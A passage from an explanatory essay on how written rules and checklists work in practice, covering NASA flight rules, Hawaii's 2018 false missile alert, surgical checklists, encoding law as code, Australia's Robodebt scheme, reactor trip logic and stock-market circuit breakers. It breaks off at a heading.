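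Suppose engineers discover a software fault that might disable the flight controls during re-entry. Software is not on the list, but the fault fits the rationale, so the shuttle should head for Northrup. A faulty wheel brake probably would not justify going there, because it matters only after touchdown. Without the rationale, a controller might treat both faults alike, since neither is on the list and both could ruin a landing.

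Even a very short reason can help. A shuttle launch rule reprinted by the National Academies forbids launching through rain, with the rationale "Thermal Tile Protection". Engineers who later developed a tougher heat shield would know they could reconsider the rule.

Some evidence suggests that knowing the reasons for a rule helps people improvise. Keyser (1974), in *Apollo Experience Report*, says that NASA had already planned a response for about 80% of the problems during Apollo flights. Staff solved the other 20% "readily" with the reasoning they had used to write the rules. However, this is NASA's account of its own work, with no comparison group. Keyser also credits the experience of developing the rules, which a newcomer cannot get by reading a printed explanation.

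Printing reasons also has drawbacks. It adds length, as with the landing rule, which fills six pages with its rationale. People in the experiments by Flanagan and colleagues also read a rule less literally when its purpose was obvious. A printed reason should therefore help most where the writers want judgement in unforeseen cases, and could do harm where they want a hard constraint that nobody reinterprets.

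### The missing step in Hawaii

On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency sent phones across the state a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The warning ended with the words "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". No missile was coming. The agency had been running a drill during a shift change.

A supervisor had telephoned the warning centre and played a recorded message imitating one from US Pacific Command. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, her Senate testimony for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), McGinnis (2018) said the recording contained both "EXERCISE EXERCISE EXERCISE" and the wording of a live alert, including "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". One employee said he had heard only the second phrase. The alert software listed a test message and a real one in the same menu. He chose the real one and clicked "yes" at the confirmation prompt.

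If the man who sent the alert sincerely believed that Hawaii was under attack, he did what the checklist required. But everyone else in the room had heard the exercise announcement. The state investigator's report, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), also records that colleagues said he had confused drills with real events at least twice before.

The staff learned of the mistake almost at once, as Oliveira's timeline shows:

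| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:06 | The employee sends the alert |
| 8:07 | Staff confirm to a caller that it is false |
| 8:09 | They start telling county officials that there is no threat |
| 8:13 | They cancel the alert, which stops it from reaching more phones but sends nothing to people who already have it |
| 8:20 | The agency's announcement appears on Twitter |
| 8:26 | An official tries to call FEMA, the federal emergency agency, and does not get through |
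| 8:30 | FEMA agrees that the agency may send a correction |
| 8:32 | The official logs in to write and send it |
| 8:45 | The correction goes out to phones, television and radio |

The agency had no procedure for telling the public that an alert was false. The last three of the 20 steps on its checklist dealt with ending an alert, but none included sending the public an all-clear. They covered a missile that Pacific Command said would not hit Hawaii, an expected impact time that passed without news, and updates to the agency's leaders.

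The drill that morning was meant to end after step 7, closing the centre's steel doors. Staff had already practised the checklist 26 times. If those drills also ended after step 7, staff had rehearsed raising an alarm many times but had never rehearsed cancelling one. Civil Beat's *Hawaii's Emergency Warning Agency Needs an Overhaul* (2018) reports that a second state inquiry criticised the agency for starting the drills with no plan for cancelling an alert.

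Some of the agency's planners had already noticed that the checklist needed an all-clear message. Oliveira concluded that the long delay would not have happened if the agency had written the procedure in the preceding two months. He also blamed a mistaken belief that the agency had to consult FEMA first. The calls to FEMA took only about four minutes, although uncertainty about who could authorise a correction may have delayed the decision to call. Writing and sending the message took another 13 minutes, most of which a message written in advance would have saved. Within two weeks, the agency had added an all-clear option to the software.

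Drills can cause false alerts, and the one in Hawaii would not have happened without a drill. Guidance from December told each shift to run the checklist at least twice a week, or about 104 times a year. If a shift sent the real message by mistake once in 1,000 drills (an invented figure), it would cause a false alert about every ten years, and several shifts together would cause one sooner. The FCC recommended practising on a closed system that cannot reach the public, so that shifts can drill often without this risk. It also told agencies to stop using "This is not a drill" in drills, according to KCUR's *FCC On Hawaii's Bogus Alert* (2018).

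Hawaii now requires two people to send an alert. McGinnis argued that a second person would have prevented this one, because only one employee thought the attack was real. As with the missile crews, the extra person could also delay a genuine warning.

NASA had used practice to improve the Apollo rules themselves. Keyser reports that crews and controllers began testing the rules in simulations about 90 days before launch, and often found that they lacked the time or data to apply one. Before the first moon landing, for example, flight controllers wanted continuous data from the lander during its descent, while the astronauts thought voice contact was enough for part of it. Simulations convinced the planners that continuous data was not essential. The final rule required an abort if the lander lost all its data early in the powered descent, but let the crew continue if they had passed a late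 checkpoint called low gate. Testing both parts of the rule required drills that continued past low gate.

### When people only fill in the form

Surgical teams use safety checklists every day, so researchers can measure what happens when hospitals introduce them. The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and the planned operation. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared results before and after eight hospitals around the world introduced it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) made the same comparison across the province.

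| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who died, before | 1.5% | 0.71% |
| Patients who died, after | 0.8% | 0.65% |
| Relative fall | 47% | 8.5% |
| Could the fall easily be chance? | No | Yes |

Ontario's weaker result does not come from a shortage of patients. According to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, the study included 109,341 before the change and 106,360 after it. A rough standard error for the difference between the two death rates is

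√(0.0071 × 0.9929 / 109,341 + 0.0065 × 0.9935 / 106,360) ≈ 0.00035

or 0.035 percentage points. A 47% fall in Ontario would have been about 0.33 points, more than nine times as large, so the study could hardly have missed it. But the checklist may still have done some good there. The observed fall of 0.06 points, give or take two standard errors, is compatible with no effect and also with a fall of about 18%.

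One explanation for the gap is that Ontario's hospitals filled in the form without changing how they worked. The province required them to publish how often they used the checklist, and they reported using it in nearly every operation. The eight hospitals, by contrast, had joined a research project that trained their staff. A nurse can tick the box for a team discussion even if no one listened. *Surgical checklists* notes that teams in some hospitals used the list less well than its designers intended.

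Another explanation is that the first study overstated the benefit. It did not assign hospitals to the checklist at random, so other improvements may have saved some of the patients. Staff may also have been more careful because researchers were watching. Before the checklist, patients in the first study died twice as often as Ontario's, so there were more deaths to prevent. The Ontario study compared only the three months before the change with the three months after, which may be too short for new habits to form.

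Later studies have had mixed results. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviews 25 of them. In one American study of 6,935 patients, the death rate went from 0.9% to 1.0%, while infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* links the hospital's checklist with 62% fewer deaths. It also cites an Australian study over about five years that found a 23% fall in deaths, and an Italian study that found 27% fewer deaths within 90 days but no difference within 30 days.

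Studies that compare patients whose teams used the checklist with patients whose teams did not are easy to misread. A team may skip the checklist because the patient is already dying, which makes skipping it look more dangerous than it is. Well-run hospitals are also more likely to use it. This could partly explain why *Compliance with the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist*, a survey of 172 health facilities in Ethiopia, found fewer deaths where staff used the checklist.

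The checklist probably helps when teams do the checks properly, but a government that only orders hospitals to use it should not expect deaths to fall by half. Reported compliance is a poor measure of whether anyone is doing the checks. An observer in the operating theatre would be a better test, but would cost more and might change how the team behaves.

### Expiry dates

The remaining features make departures from a rule harder to arrange and to hide. People use all of them, but there is little evidence of how much they help.

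An expiry date is meant to stop a temporary exception from becoming permanent. In the 2007 flight rules, NASA let the space station's roll angle exceed a limit by up to two degrees, after heating and cooling specialists had approved it. Their main approval covered only one stage of the station's construction, so engineers who wanted the exception after that stage would have needed to make the case again.

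An expiry date on a waiver forces someone to reconsider it, but this may not help much if the same person reconsiders with the same evidence and the same deadline. Each of Mulloy's O-ring waivers covered a single shuttle flight, and he renewed it every time.

An expiry date is riskier on a rule than on a waiver of that rule. NASA's *Rules for the Design, Development, Verification, and Operation of Flight Systems* (2009), for its Goddard centre, has an "expiration date" five years after its approval. The 2016 edition has a "revalidation date" instead, also after five years. The new label suits a rule for emergencies better, because nobody will think the rule has lapsed if staff forget the review. It is safer for a waiver to lapse if nobody renews it, because the original rule then applies again.

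### A log that someone reads

Workarounds and drift are hard to correct because they leave few records. NASA does record changes to its flight rules, which takes mostly clerical work. It prints a reference number beside each altered passage and lists the latest changes at the front. A reader can see that the landing rule changed in June 2007, find the request behind the change, and learn which panel reviewed it.

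Hawaii's agency could not tell from its training records which shifts had practised the missile checklist. Oliveira got his count of 26 from records of reports in the alert software. An automatic log like this is more dependable than one that busy people fill in themselves, and it also records departures that they would prefer not to report.

But a log is useless if the right people never see it, as happened with Mulloy's waivers. Before the next decision, it should reach a named person who has the power to object.

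### Approval from outside the chain of command

An outside approver helps prevent people from judging their own cases, as Mulloy did with the O-rings and as OpenAI's leadership can do with its safety framework. This works only if the approver doesn't depend on the applicant for a job or a budget and doesn't share the applicant's deadline. Two managers who both want a launch to go ahead are likely to make the same mistake.

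The evidence for this is indirect. In the European deficit case, outside bodies could expose a breach but not enforce the limit. The drawback is clearer in Hawaii, where officials believed they needed outside agreement and their first call failed while the public was still waiting.

A reasonable compromise is to require outside approval only for the more dangerous choice. A manager who wants to launch despite an open safety problem usually has time to ask someone else. Staff should be able to stop a launch or withdraw a false alarm at once. This does not help when both choices are dangerous and urgent, as with a real missile warning. In that case, a second person on the spot may be the best substitute. Another approach is to let the person in charge act first and explain later, as 14 CFR 91.3 does for pilots in an emergency.

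### Reviewing every time the rule was not used

Organisations usually investigate when someone uses an emergency rule, because a reactor shutdown or an aborted landing disrupts operations. They are less likely to notice when someone should have used the rule but didn't. To find those cases, reviewers need a record of each time the rule's condition arose, separate from the record of what people did. An airline that reviewed only aborted landings, for example, would miss every landing from an unstable approach.

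Blajev and Curtis proposed reviewing those landings too, which flight recorders make possible. The reviews take staff time, and nobody seems to have shown that they improve compliance.

A rule that applies once in forty years produces almost no cases to review, so reviewers have to examine drills and near misses. These reviews can miss the same things the rule leaves out. In December 2017, Hawaii's emergency management agency ran three surprise exercises of its missile checklist, each with a written plan, and formally reviewed them. The review did not mention that the section on ending an alert needed more work.

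## Turning a written rule into program code

The staff in Hawaii had no all-clear message on their checklist, but they could still write one once they saw they needed it. *Encoding* a written rule means turning it into instructions that a machine executes. Because a computer does only what its program specifies, the programmer must settle in advance every question that a person would settle on the spot, including questions the rule's writers never noticed.

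### Encoding one stopping rule

Suppose a chemical plant has this invented rule:

> Stop the reactor if the coolant reaches 110 degrees or stays above 90 degrees for five minutes, except during an authorised test.

An operator could follow the rule easily. To encode it, a programmer first splits it into its conditions, which here are two temperature limits, a time period and an exception. She then defines each term as something the computer can detect. "The coolant" becomes a reading from particular sensors, and "an authorised test" becomes a switch that a supervisor turns on and off. "Degrees" must mean Celsius, because 90 degrees Fahrenheit is cooler than a warm bath. An operator would know this without asking, but a sensor set to the wrong unit would shut the plant down. Next she decides how to measure the five minutes, whether the program checks the limits or the exception first, and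 what it does if the sensors fail.

Here is one possible result. The letters mark choices that the text did not settle.

```
hot_seconds = 0

every second:                                      # A
    t = highest working outlet sensor, in Celsius  # B
    if no outlet sensor works:
        t = 91                                     # C

    if t >= 110:
        stop the reactor                           # D
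    else if the test switch is on:
        hot_seconds = 0                            # E
    else if t > 90:
        hot_seconds = hot_seconds + 1
        if hot_seconds >= 300:
            stop the reactor
    else:
        hot_seconds = 0                            # F
```

| | What the text leaves open | What this program does | A reasonable alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | How often to check | Checks every second | Check every minute |
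| B | Which reading counts | Uses the highest at the outlet | Use the average |
| C | What to do without a reading | Treats the coolant as slightly too hot | Stop the reactor at once |
| D | Whether the exception covers both limits | Enforces the 110-degree limit even during a test | Let a test exceed either limit |
| E | Whether hot time during a test counts | Starts the five minutes afresh when the test ends | Count the whole hot period |
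| F | Whether a brief dip matters | Starts afresh after one cooler reading | Add up the hot time in each hour |

With only two reasonable answers to each question, the rule allows 2⁶ = 64 different programs, some of which behave very differently. Under choice F, the program will never stop the reactor if the coolant sits at 95 degrees but dips to 89 for one second every four minutes, even though the coolant is too hot more than 99% of the time. The dispute over the Iran war depended on much the same choice, because the administration treated a ceasefire as ending one 60-day period and new strikes as starting another.

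Choices that are each sensible can also be dangerous in combination. Treating a missing reading as 91 degrees looks cautious, since the reactor will stop after five minutes without data. Pausing the count during a test looks like a fair reading of the exception. But if every sensor fails during a test, this program will not stop the reactor however hot the coolant gets, because the invented 91 never reaches 110 and the test switch keeps the count from reaching five minutes. A programmer who tested each choice separately would miss this.

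### Fifty-two programmers and one speed limit

Programmers can encode even a speed limit in very different ways, though it looks much easier to encode and was Schauer's standard example of a rule that leaves little to judgement. In a 2013 experiment called *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute, listed the speed limits along the route, and asked 52 programmers to write programs that would issue tickets for the journey. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*, the programmers worked independently, and their programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

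One group of programmers was told to implement the letter of the law, another to implement its intent, and a third to work from a detailed specification. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked the specification, and that the programmers were computer science students at the West Point military academy who had two weeks for the task.

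Much of the spread comes from different ways of counting offences. A police officer with a radar gun takes a reading, stops the car and writes one ticket, so people drafting speed limits didn't need to say where one offence ends and the next begins. But a sensor in the car keeps taking readings. In an invented example, it takes one every second for an hour, and 600 of the 3,600 readings are above the limit. Those 600 readings form 20 unbroken stretches of speeding. The car goes more than 5 miles an hour over the limit in two of them, and never more than 10 over.

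| What the program counts as an offence | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Each reading above the limit | 600 |
| Each unbroken stretch above the limit | 20 |
| Each stretch more than 5 mph above it | 2 |
| Each stretch more than 10 mph above it | 0 |

Under the first program, the fine depends more on how often the sensor takes readings than on how the person drives. If the sensor took ten readings a second instead, that program would issue about 6,000 tickets for the same drive, and the others would issue about as many as before.

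Programmers who try to follow the letter still have to interpret it, because the words "55 miles an hour" set the speed limit but not how to count offences. Some students in the letter group noticed that their programs issued far more tickets than a human officer would. Most officers allow 5 to 10 miles an hour over the limit, according to Ars Technica, and the drivers in the speeding experiment by Garcia and colleagues were similarly forgiving. The car in the West Point data sometimes exceeded the limit on hills even with its cruise control set to exactly that speed. When the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, they said no, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), except for one who said yes provided she could build in a loophole for herself.

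The researchers concluded that interpretations can vary widely unless the responsible authority writes a specification and tests the software rigorously. A specification can settle whether a stretch of speeding is one offence or fifty. Whoever writes it makes that decision, so the researchers also warned against leaving such details to a contractor with no authority to make rules.

Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) developed the argument in a later article, *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*. They point out that lawmakers wrote many laws assuming, without saying so, that officials would be lenient and catch only some offenders. Code that enforces the law against every breach removes that leniency, and programmers must make every decision about context before they know the case. The article recommends that an agency that automates one stage of enforcement, such as detecting offences,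 deliberately keep people involved in another, such as deciding penalties.

Programmers can write some leniency into code. Red-light cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, which at 40 miles an hour is up to about 12 feet of travel. Automation also treats drivers alike, whereas an officer may let off the ones he likes. The experiment didn't ask 52 police officers to ticket the same journey, so it cannot show that programmers disagree more than officers do. Its stronger lesson is that a programmer's odd reading of the law affects every driver on the road, not just those one officer stops, and hardly anyone will know that the programmer had a choice.

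### Adding lawyers

The West Point students had no legal training, but legal training may not remove the differences between encodings. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Alice Witt and others in which people with similar legal training encoded Australian copyright legislation. They produced significantly different versions of the same text, even when they worked together. The paper also mentions an analysis that found 48 possible readings, some stronger than others, of a single two-sentence provision. The ambiguity came from the provision's grammar, like the doubt over whether the exception for tests covers one temperature limit or both.

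Burdon and colleagues had three legally trained coders encode an Australian law on financial products and the regulator's guide to it. The law requires a company to state which customers each product is meant for. Financial firms wanted code they could build into their systems, and the team thought the drafters might have had encoding in mind, but the law was still hard to encode. It mixes fixed requirements with clauses that allow discretion, and the guide adds the regulator's own view of what the law requires.

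The team concluded that a literal reading should be a deliberate choice, not a coder's default. They distinguish three approaches: looking for a technological way to achieve the law's aims ("technocratic"), trying to keep the law consistent with itself ("coherentist"), and asking what would make the policy work ("regulatory-instrumental"). A complex law may need a combination. This advice is useful, but two careful teams could follow it and still write different code, for much the same reason that two officials who both read a rule for its purpose can disagree.

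The most detailed evidence on mistakes is less encouraging. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) gave 15 teams a short extract from American bankruptcy law and asked them to write a program that would tell people which of their debts bankruptcy would not cancel. Nine teams had only computer scientists, mostly students, and the other six each paired a computer scientist with a law student who had legal work experience.

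The extract covers debts from fraud, child support and similar family payments, and student loans. Courts agree that each debt must be judged separately. A man who owes all three kinds may have to keep paying child support, but that doesn't affect whether he must repay his student loan. Only two of the 15 programs got this right, one from the nine teams without a law student and one from the six teams that had one.

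Some teams misread the text badly. Several thought that people could escape a debt from fraud by taking out a student loan, and built that into their programs, although one programmer remarked that it didn't seem right. Others thought that anyone who owed child support could not go bankrupt at all. A more ordinary mistake was to stop asking questions after the first "yes":

```
if the user owes money for fraud:
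    say "you cannot discharge this debt"
    finish
```

Someone who also has a student loan gets no advice about it. Three kinds of debt can occur in seven combinations (2³ − 1), and a program that stops this way gives complete advice only for the three with only one kind. A team that tested each kind of debt separately would miss the error.

The law students mostly understood the law but lost accuracy in passing it on to the programmers. They wrote outlines or flowcharts that often failed to specify what should happen after a particular answer. The programmers treated the outline as final, even when the law student tried to correct it aloud. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing the program. In the one successful mixed team, the law student kept asking how the code worked, explained court decisions along the way, and finally wrote the instructions as "if" and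 "else" statements.

The extract also lets people escape a student loan that would cause "undue hardship", a standard that judges apply case by case. None of the teams without a law student noticed that the phrase was ambiguous. Six of them asked users whether they faced undue hardship, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one left the exception out. All the mixed teams noticed the ambiguity, and five of the six resolved it with a stricter test than the courts use. For instance, many of the law students replaced a "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people above it. The sixth team told users to consult a lawyer.

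These teams were not trying to be harsh. A program can check a number such as a poverty line, but someone has to look at a person's life to judge what is "minimal". Encoding therefore tends to turn a standard into a rule, and people who choose a convenient number may unintentionally change how generous the law is. Whether that does harm depends on the rule. Replacing a vague exception with a narrow one denies relief to debtors, but in a reactor's stopping rule it might only cause a few unnecessary shutdowns.

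Escher and colleagues finally asked participants whether court clerks could use the programs to decide real cases. Fifteen of the 19 computer scientists said yes, and none of the six law students did. The experiment was far too small to show whether adding a lawyer helps, with one success in six teams against one in nine. The participants also worked remotely and finished within four and a half hours, so their results are weak evidence about a company that has refined its tax software for decades. Their working conditions do resemble those of the volunteer projects and weekend competitions in which people build many free legal tools.

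### The case for encoding

Supporters of encoding can point to a much earlier success. In 1986 Marek Sergot and colleagues turned the British Nationality Act into a *logic program*, which consists of statements that one thing is true if certain others are. One of the Act's main provisions, slightly simplified, fits this form well:

```
a person is a British citizen if
    the person was born in the United Kingdom
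    and the birth was after the Act took effect
    and a parent was then a British citizen
        or settled in the United Kingdom
```

The Act even supplies a default for missing data. If someone finds an abandoned newborn in the United Kingdom, the law presumes that the child was born there to a qualifying parent, unless somebody shows otherwise. A program can represent this by drawing that conclusion when there is no contrary evidence and withdrawing it if such evidence turns up. Other parts of the Act are less suited to code. For example, applicants for naturalisation must be of good character, and a program can only prompt an official to say whether they are.

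Burdon and colleagues think the early projects paid too little attention to interpretation. They report that Sergot and colleagues described resolving the Act's ambiguities as a matter of "little difficulty". The researchers who encoded British welfare law in 1987 did not treat the accuracy of their version as critical, because they were testing a programming method. Projects like these show that a computer can run something closely resembling a statute, but they are weaker evidence that the computer's answers would match a court's.

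Later work tries to keep the code closer to the law. Grimmelmann (2022), in *Programming Languages and Law*, describes M++, a programming language designed for the French tax code. Programs in M++ are meant to follow the tax code clause by clause, so that someone checking a clause can find the matching code. The language also suits mathematical proofs that a program is correct. Such a proof can rule out many bugs, but it shows only that the program matches a formal description of what it should do. If the person who wrote that description misread the tax code, the proof will not reveal the mistake.

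A bolder proposal is to have logicians write the legal text themselves, so that its meaning is precise from the start. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) proposes this only for well-defined areas where people want ambiguity removed. A more modest version is parallel drafting, in which people write the text and the code together. McBride and Diver discuss it in *COHUBICOL Research Study on Computational Law*, along with using a computer to check a draft's logic.

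The best argument for all these methods is that they expose gaps while the authors can still fill them. The plant's stopping rule had six, and a drafter who had seen the pseudocode could put the answers back into the text:

> Every second, take the highest reading from the coolant outlet sensors. Stop the reactor at once, even during a test, if that reading is 110°C or more or if no sensor works. Also stop it if the reading is above 90°C for a total of five minutes in any hour, not counting time during an authorised test.

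This is more than twice as long as the original, but it removes the dangerous combination of a test and failed sensors. It would help a human operator even if nobody installed the program. The same exercise would have been useful for OpenAI's instruction to "halt further development" until it had "specified" certain safeguards. To write that as a condition, someone would have had to decide, before a model reached the threshold, what counts as specified and who confirms it.

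Drafters who discover a disagreement by writing pseudocode still have to resolve it. Legislators sometimes leave a word vague because they would not have passed the law otherwise, so a drafter who insists on a definition may end up with no law. Few studies seem to have measured whether rules drafted with code cause fewer disputes later. For a short rule about an emergency, though, writing pseudocode takes only an afternoon, so even a small benefit would make it worthwhile.

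### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a mistake is encoded in a program and applied at full scale. Welfare payments depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave income for the whole year. From 2015 the Department of Human Services used those records to look for overpayments going back to the financial year 2010–11. Where it had no fortnightly figures, it divided the annual income evenly across the year, a method known as *income averaging*.

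Consider a woman who earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then loses her job. There are 26 fortnights in a year, so averaging gives her

A$26,000 / 26 = A$1,000

in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. Suppose, with invented benefit rules, that the full payment is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100.

| Each fortnight | While she worked | While she was unemployed |
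|---|---|---|
| Real income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Correct payment | A$0 | A$500 |
| Payment according to averaging | A$50 | A$50 |

She claimed only while she was unemployed and correctly received A$500 a fortnight. By the averaged figures, she was entitled to only A$50 a fortnight, so she appears to owe 13 × A$450 = A$5,850 when she actually owes nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns A$1,000 every fortnight, but many people on benefits have irregular work. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who reported to the official inquiry, points out that students are especially badly affected because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. Like the program that treated a missing temperature as 91 degrees, this one replaced an unknown figure with an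 invented one and then used it as if it had been measured. It would have been safer to raise no debt until somebody had seen the person's payslips.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that averaging, as the department used it, neither produced accurate results nor complied with the law on calculating income. The scheme therefore broke the letter of the law and defeated the purpose of recovering money that people really owed. Holmes called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", in a passage quoted in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission also heard from the mothers of people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

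The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The average was roughly A$4,300 per person.

Officials did not need a test case to know that incomes vary, so it would be wrong to blame the error on a programmer's slip. A single case like that of the woman above would have exposed it. Holmes wrote in her preface, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, that averaging without other evidence was a "patently unreliable methodology". Escher and colleagues cite research suggesting that the designers could have followed standards that lawyers and officials put to them, but preferred an efficient design that saved the government money. Better encoding methods would have made the assumption easier to see, but would not have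 stopped people who were content to rely on it.

APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, records that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but it continued for almost three more years. Oversight agencies held several inquiries during that time. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes that the final report was damning about some of these agencies, including the office of the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about government. Tribunals also rejected averaging in many individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Such a ruling could cancel one person's debt, but the department kept using the same method for everyone else. The commission's 57 recommendations, listed in The Standard's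 *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*, included a body with the power to monitor automated decision-making, which could examine the method itself instead of one debt at a time.

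## Machines that act on a rule without asking a person

People who received a Robodebt letter could dispute the debt, and some won. Other machines act within seconds, before anyone can object. Engineers have long trusted such machines to shut down nuclear reactors, and stock exchanges use them to stop trading in a crash. The Soviet Union built one that could pass on the authority to launch its missiles.

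### Any two of four sensors

When a measurement such as pressure passes a limit, a nuclear reactor's protection system inserts control rods into the core to stop the chain reaction. This is called a *trip*. In a common design, four separate channels, each with its own sensor, take the same measurement, and the system trips the reactor if any two of them signal danger.

Let q be the chance that a channel fails to signal a real danger, and s the chance that it signals a danger that isn't there. The system misses a real danger only if at least three channels fail. There are four ways to choose which three, and one way for all four to fail, so if they fail independently,

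chance of a missed trip = 4q³(1 − q) + q⁴ ≈ 4q³

A false trip takes at least two false signals, and there are six possible pairs of channels:

chance of a false trip = 6s²(1 − s)² + 4s³(1 − s) + s⁴ ≈ 6s²

If both kinds of error happen 1% of the time (an invented figure), the system misses about 4 real dangers in a million and trips falsely about 6 times in 10,000. The table compares other arrangements.

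| What trips the reactor | Missed trips | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| A single channel | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Either of two | 1 in 10,000 | about 2 in 100 |
| Both of two | about 2 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Any two of three | about 3 in 10,000 | about 3 in 10,000 |
| Any two of four | about 4 in a million | about 6 in 10,000 |
| At least one from each of two pairs | about 2 in 10,000 | about 4 in 10,000 |

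When any two of four channels can trip the reactor, false trips are about 150 times as likely as missed ones. That suits a reactor, because a false trip loses some electricity output, while a missed one could let the core melt. Technicians can also take one channel out for repair, and any two of the remaining three can still trigger a trip. Some General Electric reactors use the arrangement in the last row, which also has four channels but misses a danger about 50 times as often, because two failures in the same pair are enough to prevent a trip.

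All these figures are correct only if the channels fail independently. Suppose that 1% of each channel's failures to signal come from a cause that disables all four at once, such as a calibration mistake. The chance of a missed trip from that cause alone is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, which is 25 times the figure in the table. Adding a fifth channel with the same weakness would hardly reduce the chance of a missed trip.

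The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has records of such faults. For NRC's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System*, engineers went through about 15,000 events from 1984 to 1995 and separated single failures from those with a shared cause. NRC's *Combustion Engineering Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* uses operating data up to 1998 to estimate how often another builder's systems would fail. In General Electric reactors, NRC found that a liquid used to seal screw threads had caused several significant shared failures. In such a case, the rods might not have moved properly even if every sensor had worked.

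Plants had to test a tenth of their control rods every four months, and according to the NRC study, this probably exposed such problems before they became catastrophic. Sampling is good at detecting faults that many rods share. In a hypothetical reactor with 180 rods, a random test of 18 would miss a fault affecting 36 of them less than 2% of the time. The same test would miss a fault in only one rod 90% of the time, but one bad rod matters much less.

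A reactor can still be dangerous after a trip. The reactors at Three Mile Island and Fukushima shut down automatically, as they should have, but the fuel kept giving off heat and people had to keep it cool. Shutting down was a quick, simple decision that could be automated, but the operators had to make the difficult decisions that followed.

### American trading halts

On 19 October 1987 American share prices fell 22.6%. The exchanges responded with *circuit breakers*, rules that stop all trading for a while when a market index falls by a set amount. At first, a fall of 250 points in the Dow Jones index, then about 12%, stopped trading for an hour. As share prices rose, a limit set in points was still precise, but it represented a smaller percentage fall. In October 1997 a fall of only 4.5% stopped trading, even though the exchanges had raised the first limit to 350 points.

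The present rules use percentages. Every second, a computer compares the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with its value at the previous day's close. Before 3:25 p.m., a fall of 7% stops trading for 15 minutes, and so does a fall of 13%. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the day.

The 7% limit stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the Covid pandemic spread:

| Date | Trading stopped at | Lowest point that day | At the close |
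|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −9.8% | −5.2% |

On 16 March trading had been open for one second when it was halted. These figures come from the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which representatives of the exchanges and several large trading firms wrote at the regulator's request. The group concluded that the halts had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed the market. Prices swung less from second to second after trading resumed, though they fell below the 7% line again on all four days. The calming effect is plausible but unproven, because nobody can rerun those days without the halts.

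Part of the process was also manual. The main futures exchange, where people trade contracts on the index's future value, did not receive the automatic halt message. Its staff learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later. About 4,400 contracts were traded in those minutes.

Exchanges rehearse trading halts four times a year. While preparing a 2019 test of what would happen after a 20% fall, they found they had different plans for opening the next morning, and they later agreed on one. Preparing a similar test might have shown Hawaii's agency that it had no all-clear message. A 2022 filing with the SEC, the US market regulator, made the tests compulsory for exchanges and required a report after every halt.

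### Four days in China

China introduced a circuit breaker on the first trading day of 2016. According to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, a rise or fall of 5% in the CSI 300 share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a rise or fall of 7% stopped it for the day.

China's circuit breaker came into use immediately. On 4 January the 5% limit stopped trading at about 1:13 p.m., according to CFA Institute's *China’s Circuit Breaker* (2016). Prices plunged again when trading resumed, and the drop soon reached 7%. On 7 January the market closed for the day less than half an hour after opening, and that evening the regulator suspended the rule. Its spokesman said the circuit breaker was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good, according to Reuters' *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016).

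Analysts told Reuters that China's limits of 5% and 7% were too low and too close together. American officials had learned this in October 1997, when their second limit closed the market for the day at a fall of about 7%, less than half an hour after trading had resumed from the first halt. The Working Group's history records the view that low limits, set close together, may have added to the selling once people saw that the next one would end the day. The United States later abandoned those limits, which were almost the same as China's.

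### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

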